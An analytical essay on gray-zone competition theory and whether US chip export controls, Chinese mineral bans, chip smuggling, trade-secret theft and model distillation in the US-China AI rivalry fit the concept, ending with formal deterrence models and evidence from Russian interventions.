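# Gray-zone competition theory and the US-China AI rivalry

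## What gray-zone competition means

Gray-zone competition is rivalry in which states seek gains through hostile or coercive acts that go beyond ordinary peacetime competition but stay short of war. The gray zone covers all such acts, including punitive sanctions, network intrusions, and harassment by coast guards.

In a typical incident on December 5, 2026, a Chinese coast guard ship turned its water cannon on the BRP Teresa Magbanua, one of the Philippine coast guard's largest patrol vessels. The Philippine ship had gone out to stop a Chinese vessel from surveying waters more than 100 nautical miles off the coast of the northern Philippines. Manila counts those waters as part of its exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state holds rights over resources and research. According to ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026), Manila responded with a diplomatic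 protest, and the United States, its treaty ally, condemned "repeated aggressive actions" and called on China to stop the research.

Neither side treated this as war, and their descriptions of it show why. China's coast guard presented it as a police action. In *CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, its spokesperson cited the country's Coast Guard Law and described verbal warnings, "navigation control" and the water cannon as lawful steps to protect a survey ship. Manila complained that its rights under the law of the sea had been breached, which is a matter for diplomats and courts. Washington has often said that it must defend the Philippines against an "armed attack", but this time it referred to safety of life at sea. The Philippine crew could leave, endure the water cannon or fire first.

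### Mazarr's definition

The standard account of such behavior is *Mastering the Gray Zone* (2015), a study for the US Army War College by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Mazarr writes mainly about China, Russia and Iran, which want to change parts of the existing distribution of power but also profit from trade and fear a large war. He calls such states measured revisionists. They move in gradual steps, whereas a conventional campaign (his example is the US-led expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait) seeks a decisive result within a set period. They rely mostly on tools other than military force, such as sanctions, propaganda, cyberattacks and fishing fleets, and try to keep each step under the threshold, the point at which the target would answer with military force.

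Mazarr adds that the steps must belong to a planned campaign. One blast from a water cannon qualifies only if it is part of a series with a larger aim, and outsiders can seldom prove that such a plan exists. He concedes that the evidence of states choosing gray-zone strategy as a distinct alternative to war "remains inconclusive". He also doubts that the strategy works as well as its reputation suggests, because a state will have trouble making large and timely gains while avoiding a serious response.

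Donald Stoker and Craig Whiteside's article *Blurred Lines* (2020), which argues for dropping the term "gray zone", traces it to a 1995 article on international law. Japan's 2010 defense guidelines used it for confrontations over territory, sovereignty and economic interests that do not grow into wars. It caught on in the United States only in 2015, after General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command, told Congress about conflicts outside the "traditional peace-or-war construct". He was speaking of both Russia and the Islamic State, two very different adversaries, and such broad usage has been a problem for the concept ever since.

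### Where the threshold lies

Mazarr's account depends on the idea of a threshold, which can mean a legal rule, a public warning, or a limit that exists only in the minds of the other side's leaders.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states, while Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Because the wording differs, a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to fight back. The International Court of Justice confirmed this gap in 1986. It ruled that Nicaragua's help to rebels in El Salvador was not an armed attack, so the United States could not justify its support for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, as collective self-defense. Mazarr cites this case and argues that one goal of gray-zone strategy is to stay within the gap.

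A June 2024 clash at Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippines keeps a military outpost, shows how the legal test works in practice. Manila accused Chinese coast guard crews of ramming Philippine boats, puncturing them with bladed weapons and seizing guns. A Filipino sailor lost a thumb. Beijing maintained that its crews had acted lawfully. The Philippine national security adviser, Eduardo Año, quoted in the Inquirer's *China's actions in WPH not 'armed attack' by int'l definition* (2024), said that the clash met neither the Article 51 standard nor that of the US-Philippine defense treaty, because an armed attack means the use of military force. The executive secretary, Lucas Bersamin, was less definite in The Star's *Philippines says latest China clash won't trigger US treaty* (2024), saying that the government was "not yet ready to classify this as an armed attack" and that the clash was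 "probably a misunderstanding or an accident". His "not yet ready" suggests that the target government has some say in whether an incident counts as an armed attack, and it may have good reasons to say that it doesn't.

A declared red line is a government's statement of what it will not accept. Less than three weeks before that clash, the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., drew one at an Asian security conference. In the *Question and Answer Session at the 21st IISS Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024), he said that the willful killing of a Filipino would come "very, very close to what we define as an act of war". Such a line warns a rival where to stop, but it also hints at how much the rival may do before then. The loss of a thumb in the clash fell short of Marcos's line. Governments can also weaken their declared lines when questioned. In October 2026 the Philippine defense secretary,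 Gilberto Teodoro, said that it would be an "act of war" for China to remove the ship that Manila keeps grounded at the shoal, then explained that an act of war need not put the two countries in a state of war. Global Times' *Teodoro charges at China with a paper shield* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, took the clarification as proof of a bluff.

Whether a war starts depends in the end on how much the rival will privately tolerate, and that limit is not written down anywhere. Adam Elkus, a security analyst and one of the concept's main critics, observed in *50 Shades of Gray* (2015) that no such limit is permanent. He lists one country's ban on drugs and the safety of students abroad among the causes of past wars. Pakistan has long sponsored militants against India in the belief that India would not retaliate, but Elkus notes that India has grown steadily more likely to do so. Mazarr's own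 example of a bad guess is North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which its backers expected the United States to let pass. The example is awkward because a full invasion is not a small step, but it shows how badly a government can misread an opponent that has not made up its mind.

### Deterrence, salami tactics and the fait accompli

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting, either by threatening punishment or by making the act unlikely to succeed. In the classic form, as Stevenson (2017) describes it in *Gray Zone Deterrence*, the defender must convince the rival that it will be punished if it acts and will not be punished if it holds back. Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped the theory, saw that a threat is only as credible as the commitment behind it, and that the limits of a commitment are unclear. For example, no country goes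 to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border.

Salami tactics exploit those edges. The aggressor makes a series of gains, each too small to justify a forceful response. In Schelling's example, a parent tells a child to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts its feet in, then stands up, with no more of it in the water than before. It wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out. Before long the parent is calling to the child not to swim out of sight. No single step clearly deserved punishment when compared with what the parent had just allowed. States can also probe a commitment and, if they meet resistance, pretend that the trespass was a mistake. Each unpunished gain makes the defender's next threat a little harder to believe. Researchers writing for the website E-International Relations interpret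 the aggressor's restraint more favorably, as a sign that deterrence has partly worked. That idea belongs to the formal models of conflict.

A fait accompli is a quicker tactic, in which one state takes a limited gain before another can react, leaving the other to accept the loss or fight to reverse it. The political scientist Dan Altman made this the center of his account of crises in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015). He describes a challenger who takes things and a defender who draws red lines to prevent the taking, whereas scholars had mostly explained crises as contests of resolve, in which a state gets its way by making a threat the other side believes. Unlike a threat, which works only if the victim gives something up, a fait accompli does not need the victim to do anything. Altman's examples go beyond land seizures to include Israel's 1981 airstrike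 on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* quotes Dan Altman's count of 112 land grabs by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, against thirteen publicly declared threats that won territory. The count leaves out private threats and covers only land, so it does not show that faits accomplis beat threats in other kinds of dispute. His book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes the book as finding that states today more often seize small areas and then try to avoid war, but that miscalculated faits accomplis have set off many of the wars since 1945. The second finding is a reason to doubt that gray-zone competition is safe.

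Altman regards salami tactics as repeated faits accomplis. Mazarr prefers a wider meaning, in which a slice can also be a legal claim, a propaganda campaign or supplies for a friendly militia. The wider meaning suits rivalries that are not about land.

### Is the concept useful?

Elkus objects that the term is too broad. Officials and analysts had applied it to Russia's annexation of Crimea, Chinese claims at sea, the civil wars in Syria and Iraq, and the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria, although the factions in Syria were fighting for survival and holding very little back. He also thinks the term renames what strategists already understood. "Limited war" covers fighting that governments restrain for political reasons, as when the United States did not attack the Chinese mainland during the Korean War. Schelling's term "compellence" covers hurting an opponent until it does what you want.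 Elkus considers staying under an opponent's threshold common sense.

Mazarr replied a week later. In *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (2015), he granted that the discussion was muddled and the methods mostly old, though "only to a degree", and he excluded terrorism, insurgency and campaigns that mix in regular combat from the gray zone. He argued that nuclear weapons and economic interdependence had made states unusually averse to major war, and that new tools, from cyberattacks to the building of artificial islands, let them achieve more without it. In his rejoinder, *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (2015), Elkus pointed out that Hitler's Germany had pursued gradual, coordinated gains below the British and French threshold in the 1930s. He added that nuclear weapons may make such adventures possible, since Russia could act in Ukraine under the protection of its arsenal.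 Mazarr makes a similar point in his monograph, so the two disagree less about nuclear weapons than the exchange suggests.

Stoker and Whiteside have a more practical worry, that governments could lose track of whether they are at war or at peace. They argue that a state in armed conflict is at war and that otherwise it is at peace, where competition is normal. Washington kept the two distinct throughout the Cold War, when confusing them could have led to nuclear war. Stoker and Whiteside also fault Mazarr for defining the gray zone against "major war" without defining that term, and they consider the usual academic threshold, more than 50,000 American troops and at least 1,000 battle deaths, arbitrary. Mazarr's own chart of gray-zone tools supports their criticism, because it includes trade policy, signing treaties and making alliances. If those count, it is hard to say what peacetime statecraft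 would not.

Nadia Schadlow defended the term "gray zone" in the Hudson Institute's *It's A Gray, Gray World*. She asked what Stoker and Whiteside would call China's artificial islands, which changed who controls a sea without any violence, or its effort to get Europeans to buy telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. They could consistently answer "peacetime competition", but the two sides disagree over whether that label gives a government enough to act on. Schadlow thinks it leads to complacency, while Stoker and Whiteside worry that calling such actions "gray zone" encourages militarism.

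The criticism that the gray-zone concept is unoriginal is largely correct but does little harm, since a name for old practices can still be useful. The criticism that it is too broad is more serious. The historian Hal Brands accepted it in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) and concluded that the concept is worth saving only if writers define it narrowly, as Mazarr's three core features do. The term has remained popular without an agreed definition, and Milevski's *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?* (2024) still counted it among the most fashionable strategic ideas in the United States.

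Feng Jin (2019), in *The Gray Zone Issue*, a paper for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, objects that most of the literature takes an American view in which China's acts are revisionist, dangerous or illegal, and largely leaves out China's view. Jin argues that a rising power bends the rules because it had little part in writing them, and that a dominant power reinterprets the same rules once they stop serving it. Jin's table lists accusations against both countries. Those against China include cyber espionage, the use of paramilitary forces at sea and the cutting off of rare earth supplies to Japan. Those against the United States include cyber operations, sanctions, export restrictions and naval patrols through waters China claims. Some entries, such as Washington's withdrawal of an invitation to a naval exercise, stretch the term as far as Mazarr's chart does. But Jin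 is right that dominant powers also use gray-zone methods. Elkus had already made this point from the American side, noting that the United States, Britain and France all used such methods while defending the existing order. It is better to define the gray zone by what states do, regardless of whether they want to overturn that order.

That matters for artificial intelligence, where both powers act and each regards the other as the aggressor. So far, writers have applied the concept to AI mainly as a label for tools. Plummer (2025), in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, treats AI as a means of accelerating influence operations, economic pressure and cyber campaigns, and proposes rules for which uses the United States should forbid itself. Applying the concept to the contest over who builds the strongest AI is an inference by analogy. Schadlow's Huawei example and Jin's mention of export restrictions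 are the closest support for it. The analogy has some appeal because the United States and China are nuclear powers with strong reasons to avoid war, and each can still do a good deal to slow the other's AI industry or steal from it without using military force. Whether the research on islands and coast guards carries over depends on three questions. Could a contest that both governments mean to keep below the threshold of war escalate anyway, and how? How can either government signal what it will not tolerate when so many of the acts are secret or deniable? What has allowed rivals to cooperate during such contests before?

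## Which moves in the AI rivalry fit the concept

Those questions arise only for acts that belong in the gray zone, and much of what Washington and Beijing do to each other over AI may not. The definition implies four tests. An act must be hostile or coercive enough to go beyond ordinary peacetime competition, it must stay under the threshold, a state must be behind it, and it should belong to a gradual campaign with a larger aim. The threshold test excludes few acts here, since neither government is likely to open fire over an export license or a copied model, so the other three matter more.

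Classifying moves in the AI rivalry as gray-zone activity mostly relies on analogy, though Rakotoarimanga (2025), in *Semiconductor Grey-Zone Warfare*, counts industrial espionage, covert procurement and regulatory pressure in the chip trade as gray-zone activity.

### US export controls

Developers train advanced AI models on large numbers of specialized chips, many of them from the US company Nvidia. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of these chips and the tools for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, says in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that their purpose is to keep China from modernizing its military with critical technologies.

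Each rule has produced a workaround. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, explains that the first rules relied on a limit on how fast chips exchange data. Manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Developers could also use larger numbers of weaker chips. Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and again in December 2024. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the controls.

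The United States then loosened its policy for one class of chips. Until January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell China the more powerful Nvidia H200 or its equivalents. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to US customers, and it must give priority to American orders. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under license, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China had ordered few of them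 because it was trying to build its own chip industry.

The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could instead rent time on chips someone else owned. For nearly twenty years, US policy had not counted cloud computing as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, used rented computing to get access to Nvidia's A100 chips.

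On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved against such rentals by requiring data centers abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The 132-page rule also requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way got 90 days to obtain the licenses, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

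### China's countermeasures

China's strongest source of leverage is its control over minerals. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that Beijing quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to US military users after Washington expanded the chip controls in December 2024. By May 2025, its retaliation included bans on critical minerals and on rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. The Cairo Review expected the bans to halt production at electric-vehicle makers and other companies. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified further countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

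Such measures are public, and governments can withdraw them. Washington temporarily withdrew a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026.

### Smuggling and theft

The covert side of the chip trade is harder to document. The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal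 inquiry. US policymakers are also examining whether a businesswoman linked to the company is an asset of the Chinese government, which would make the case look more like a state operation than a customs offense.

The US government was slow to respond. Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. The Philippine government seems to have had a similar concern when it declined to call the clash at Second Thomas Shoal an armed attack.

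In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become technology chief of one Chinese startup and then founded another. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, but the government need not have asked for the theft. Ding had also applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's city government, promising to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. The application suggests that he expected the state to reward him, but it doesn't show that the state directed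 him.

In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities tied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that had given the company seed money. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) describes the stolen material as technology for AI infrastructure, the systems that run Google's models.

A thief would gain more from a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed export controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Neither the Ding case nor the US government's September 2026 accusations against Chinese AI companies concern stolen weights.

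### Distillation

Those accusations concern distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers around the world use it, and some Chinese researchers openly describe how they apply it to American models. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. The team then used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Distillation attracts developers short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then use it many times.

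On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies hid where their requests came from by using proxies known as "transfer stations", spread the requests over many providers and switched automatically when one blocked them. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale, its concealment and the extraction of capabilities that US developers restrict.

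In the advisory, the agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The list may include material for later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong. The discrepancy does not clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason for caution about claims that outsiders cannot check.

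China's foreign ministry dismissed the charges, Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Chinese regulators had already defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, the regulators said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors.

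Accounts also differ on how much of China's progress distillation explains. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its account, since Washington has a stronger case for restrictions if the progress was stolen, and Chinese developers want credit for their engineering. Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, so it is unlikely to explain all of the progress. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

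### How each move scores

The table applies the tests to each move. "Deniable" means that the state could plausibly disown the act, whether or not it was responsible.

| Move | Who acts | Open or deniable | Legal? | Reversible? | Fit with the gray zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | US government | Open | Yes under US law; China rejects their reach abroad | Yes | Poor |
| Trade-secret sanctions | US government | Open | Yes under US law | Yes | Poor |
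| Mineral and rare-earth bans | Chinese government | Open | Yes under Chinese law; other states may dispute them | Yes, apart from lost production | Partial |
| Renting chips abroad | Chinese companies | Mostly open | Largely, until November 2026 | Access can end; models already trained remain | Poor |
| Chip smuggling | Traders and intermediaries; state role unproven | Deniable | No under US law | Only if authorities recover the chips | Good if a state is behind it |
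| Theft of trade secrets or weights | Insiders or hackers; state role varies | Deniable | No under US law | No | Good if a state is behind it |
| Published distillation | Chinese universities and companies | Open | Generally; may breach terms of use | No | Poor |
| Disguised mass distillation | Chinese companies, "likely" with official awareness | Deniable | Disputed; breaches terms of use | No | Partial |

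The case for placing export controls in the gray zone is stronger than it may appear from the table. Washington has tightened them step by step to hold back a rival. Rakotoarimanga argues that control over chips and design software lets a state steer a competitor's progress without open confrontation. The rules of November 2026 also put pressure on third countries such as Malaysia. But when a government publishes a 132-page rule that states its purpose, its rival knows who acted and why. Refusing to sell one's own goods is also an old part of peacetime statecraft. If such refusals count as gray-zone moves, the concept becomes as broad as Mazarr's chart, which included trade policy and treaties.

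China's mineral bans come closer to fitting the concept because they are punitive. By banning rare earth exports, China can stop production at car factories that have nothing to do with AI in order to change a policy on chips. Mazarr and others include punitive sanctions in the gray zone, although these bans lack the ambiguity of one ship shoving another at sea.

Covert acquisition has that ambiguity, but it fits the concept less well because the state's role is unclear. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, not that it ordered it. AsiaOne reports that official Chinese documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to use American models. The companies may be acting only for profit, in which case this is large-scale commercial copying. If Beijing knowingly shelters them, they are more like China's fishing fleets, which fish for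 a living and also serve the state's maritime claims.

The United States also has a deniable option. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise US companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. A Chinese developer might never learn why its model performed worse, and the American company could blame an ordinary error. This would fit the gray-zone concept better than any export rule if the government were running the campaign, rather than companies protecting their own products.

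Open and covert moves also encourage each other. Rakotoarimanga expects tighter controls to push companies toward intermediaries and offshore distributors, and to make design data a more tempting target for hackers. A theory of gray-zone conflict that covered only the smuggling would leave out the controls that drive it.

### Who is upsetting the status quo

Washington treats its technological lead as the status quo. The January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain US "technological superiority", and the three agencies present distillation as a threat to American technological leadership. On this view, controls protect the status quo, and Chinese companies erode it by smuggling and copying.

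Beijing bases its objections on open trade. Its foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington applies its laws to other countries' companies, in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule undermines the international economic order. It also credited the rise of Chinese AI to long-term basic research and protested an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China also accuses the US of espionage. The commerce ministry threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law against US spying on Chinese companies in China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026), and the foreign ministry accuses the NSA of hacking China's national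 timekeeping center.

An essay in the Cairo Review largely takes China's side on who started the rivalry. It argues that Washington turned a concern about AI misuse into a campaign against one country, even though the leading Chinese AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. US officials answer that civilian technology can still strengthen an army.

The timing partly supports each side. The sweeping chip controls of October 2022 restricted a trade that had been much freer, and Beijing imposed its mineral restrictions of December 2024 in response to a later round. But Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, five months before the first of those controls, so they cannot explain that theft. Companies in both countries also borrow from each other. American developers now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs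 are quietly building on each other's models*. The two practices differ, though, because Chinese developers release those models for others to use, while the companies in the advisory allegedly disguised their access.

### How AI differs from territory

Theories of gray-zone conflict grew largely out of disputes over land and sea, where state vessels apply much of the pressure. In AI, the main actors are private companies. Identifying a coast guard ship also identifies the government responsible, but identifying DeepSeek or Megaspeed doesn't show whether Beijing ordered, tolerated or failed to notice what the company did. Governments also find it harder to restrain companies than their own ships. Xi could order a coast guard captain to turn back, but to end distillation he would have to police many companies, their suppliers and a gray market of resellers. On the American side, Nvidia profits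 from sales that Washington wants to limit.

A lead in AI, unlike a reef, also keeps moving. The H200, which the US government once presumed it would never license for China, is now Nvidia's second-tier chip. Training a model on answers from last year's American models helps a Chinese company catch up with last year's level. A fait accompli therefore settles less than it does at sea, because the taker must keep taking and the victim can respond by moving further ahead. Bessent described this response as his policy when he called the lead of American laboratories the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. However, the victim has fewer ways to undo the loss than it would with an island, which the taker can vacate, because the rival's engineers will keep what they have learned.

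That reasoning would fail if one advance could make a lead permanent. A Cairo Review essay describes a belief among US officials that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human abilities across the board, will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The lead would then be more like territory, which one side can seize and hold. The essay calls the idea speculative and the policy built on it dangerous.

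Finally, progress in AI is hard to see. Satellites can photograph a new runway on a reef, but companies develop AI models inside data centers and decide what to disclose. The three US agencies say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. Chips can surprise observers too. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor, much more advanced than the 14-to-16-nanometer level at which US controls were meant to stop Chinese manufacturers.

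In Schelling's story, the parent can see how far the child has waded in. A government that wants to punish a rival for coming too close in AI must first estimate where the rival stands, and the estimate may be too high or too low.

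## Why states stop short of war: the formal models

A state may stop short of war because it fears its rival's response, or because low-level pressure is the most efficient way to get what it wants. Misjudgment between rivals matters more in the first case, because in the second, threats of war have little to do with the state's behavior. Political scientists have built formal models to separate these explanations. A formal model treats a conflict as a game. The modeler specifies the players, what each can do, what each knows and what each outcome is worth to them, and then finds the choices that neither player would want to change given the other's.

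Most of these models start from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon posed in 1995. Both sides lose lives and wealth in a war, so there should be some division of the disputed prize that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to agree is private information. A state knows its own strength and will to fight better than its rival does, so the rival may demand too much. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may be tempted to fight a preventive war while it still can. Early models allowed only a settlement or a decisive war, which left out sanctions, cyberattacks and water cannons.

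### Two explanations of restraint

*The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) models a challenger that can do nothing, press a defender with more or less force, or go to war. The challenger chooses knowing that the defender may respond to pressure by escalating.

According to the efficiency explanation, new tools such as cyber operations have made low-level aggression so effective that it gives the challenger its best return. The challenger would behave much the same even if the defender could not fight, so its gray-zone activity is a sign that deterrence has failed. According to the deterrence explanation, the challenger would like to do more but settles for a weaker method because it believes the defender would fight, so its gray-zone activity is a sign that deterrence has partly worked.

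*Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the research for a general audience and suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. It proposes comparing cases in which the defender is more willing to go to war with cases in which it is less willing. If the challenger acts more mildly when the defender is readier to fight, fear is restraining it. If its behavior stays the same, it probably never took the threat into account.

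### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers, not ones taken from the model in *The Shadow of Deterrence*. Suppose the challenger picks an intensity *a*. It gains 10*a* at the defender's expense, and its effort subtracts 5*a*², leaving a payoff of 10*a* − 5*a*². The defender goes to war if its loss to the challenger, 10*a*, exceeds its loss from war, which is 4.

If the defender could not fight, the challenger would choose an intensity of *a* = 1, which gives it its highest payoff, 5. But the defender will fight over any intensity above 0.4, so the challenger stops at 0.4 and gets 3.2.

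| Situation | Level the challenger would like | Highest level the defender tolerates | Level chosen | Challenger's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's cost of war is 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Defender is readier to fight (cost of war 3) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.55 |
| Defender cannot fight | 1 | No limit | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of war is 4, with countermeasures | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Countermeasures such as better cyber defenses or more patrol ships raise the challenger's cost of applying pressure, from 5*a*² to 15*a*² in the last row. The higher cost alone makes the challenger stop at 0.33, below the level that would start a war, so a slightly more warlike defender would not change its choice. Whether the risk of war or the cost of pressure restrains a state can therefore change from year to year.

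If the challenger could also start a war worth 2 to it, it would prefer pressure before the countermeasures, when pressure yields 3.2, and war afterward, when pressure yields only 1.67. The switch comes when the cost term passes 12.5. Until then the challenger keeps its pressure at 0.4. The defender loses 4 whether it faces that pressure or a war, so it gains nothing from the money it spent on countermeasures. If war were worth only 1 to the challenger, the challenger would accept the 1.67 and the defender's loss would fall to 3.33.

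The example matches Gannon and colleagues' finding that better gray-zone defenses can bring more peace but can also provoke the challenger to escalate to war. Delafield and colleagues conclude that NATO should improve its capabilities at every level of conflict, so that an adversary facing good low-level defenses does not find a larger attack more attractive. In the example, that means lowering the value of war from 2 to 1 as well as making pressure less worthwhile.

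### The evidence from Russia

Delafield and colleagues tested the two explanations on 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018. They report that Russia intervened less intensely against members of NATO, the US-led mutual defense alliance. Russia sometimes used special operations forces in countries with weak protection, but shifted to cyberattacks and attempted election interference in countries with strong protection.

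Delafield and colleagues add three cases. Estonia joined NATO in 2004, and when it moved a Soviet-era statue in 2007, Russia responded with cyberattacks that Estonian police could handle. Georgia had only a loose promise of future membership, and Russia invaded it openly with massed conventional forces in 2008. Ukraine had no formal commitment either, but it borders several NATO members. Russia seized Crimea with disguised troops in 2014 and backed separatists in the east. Crimea's naval port made Ukraine more valuable to Moscow than Georgia, so if Russia had followed only its own interests, it should have fought harder in Ukraine. They think Russia held back there because NATO was closer.

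The comparison between Georgia and Ukraine is open to question. Russia used milder methods in Ukraine, but the result was not milder, since it annexed Crimea and annexed nothing in Georgia. The larger dataset has a selection problem because NATO did not choose its members at random. Russia might have treated the countries that joined more gently anyway, for instance because they mattered less to it. Russia's record also cannot show how China behaves. Gannon and colleagues conclude only that Russian activity "appears, in part, to be restrained" by NATO.

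Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test, and it came after the data ended. Less than six weeks earlier, on January 16, with Russian troops massing on the border, *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* (Gannon, Gartzke et al. 2022) argued that Russia was considering war because it was losing in the gray zone. Ukraine's army had become better at fighting the separatists, helped by $2.5 billion in American aid since 2014, and Russian subversion had driven Ukraine toward the West. Moscow could accept defeat, postpone it or start a large war in which it expected its conventional superiority to prevail. Washington had indicated that it would impose sanctions but not send many troops.

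This fits the worked example closely because countermeasures reduced the value of pressure while the value of war stayed high. The result supports the theory, although the authors had not made a firm forecast and thought the buildup might be a bluff. The invasion also has other plausible causes, including a Russian belief that Ukraine would collapse quickly. The authors concluded from the crisis that a government that wants stability may have to tolerate some gray-zone activity, and that one that wants to deny its rival any gains should also prepare for a conventional war.

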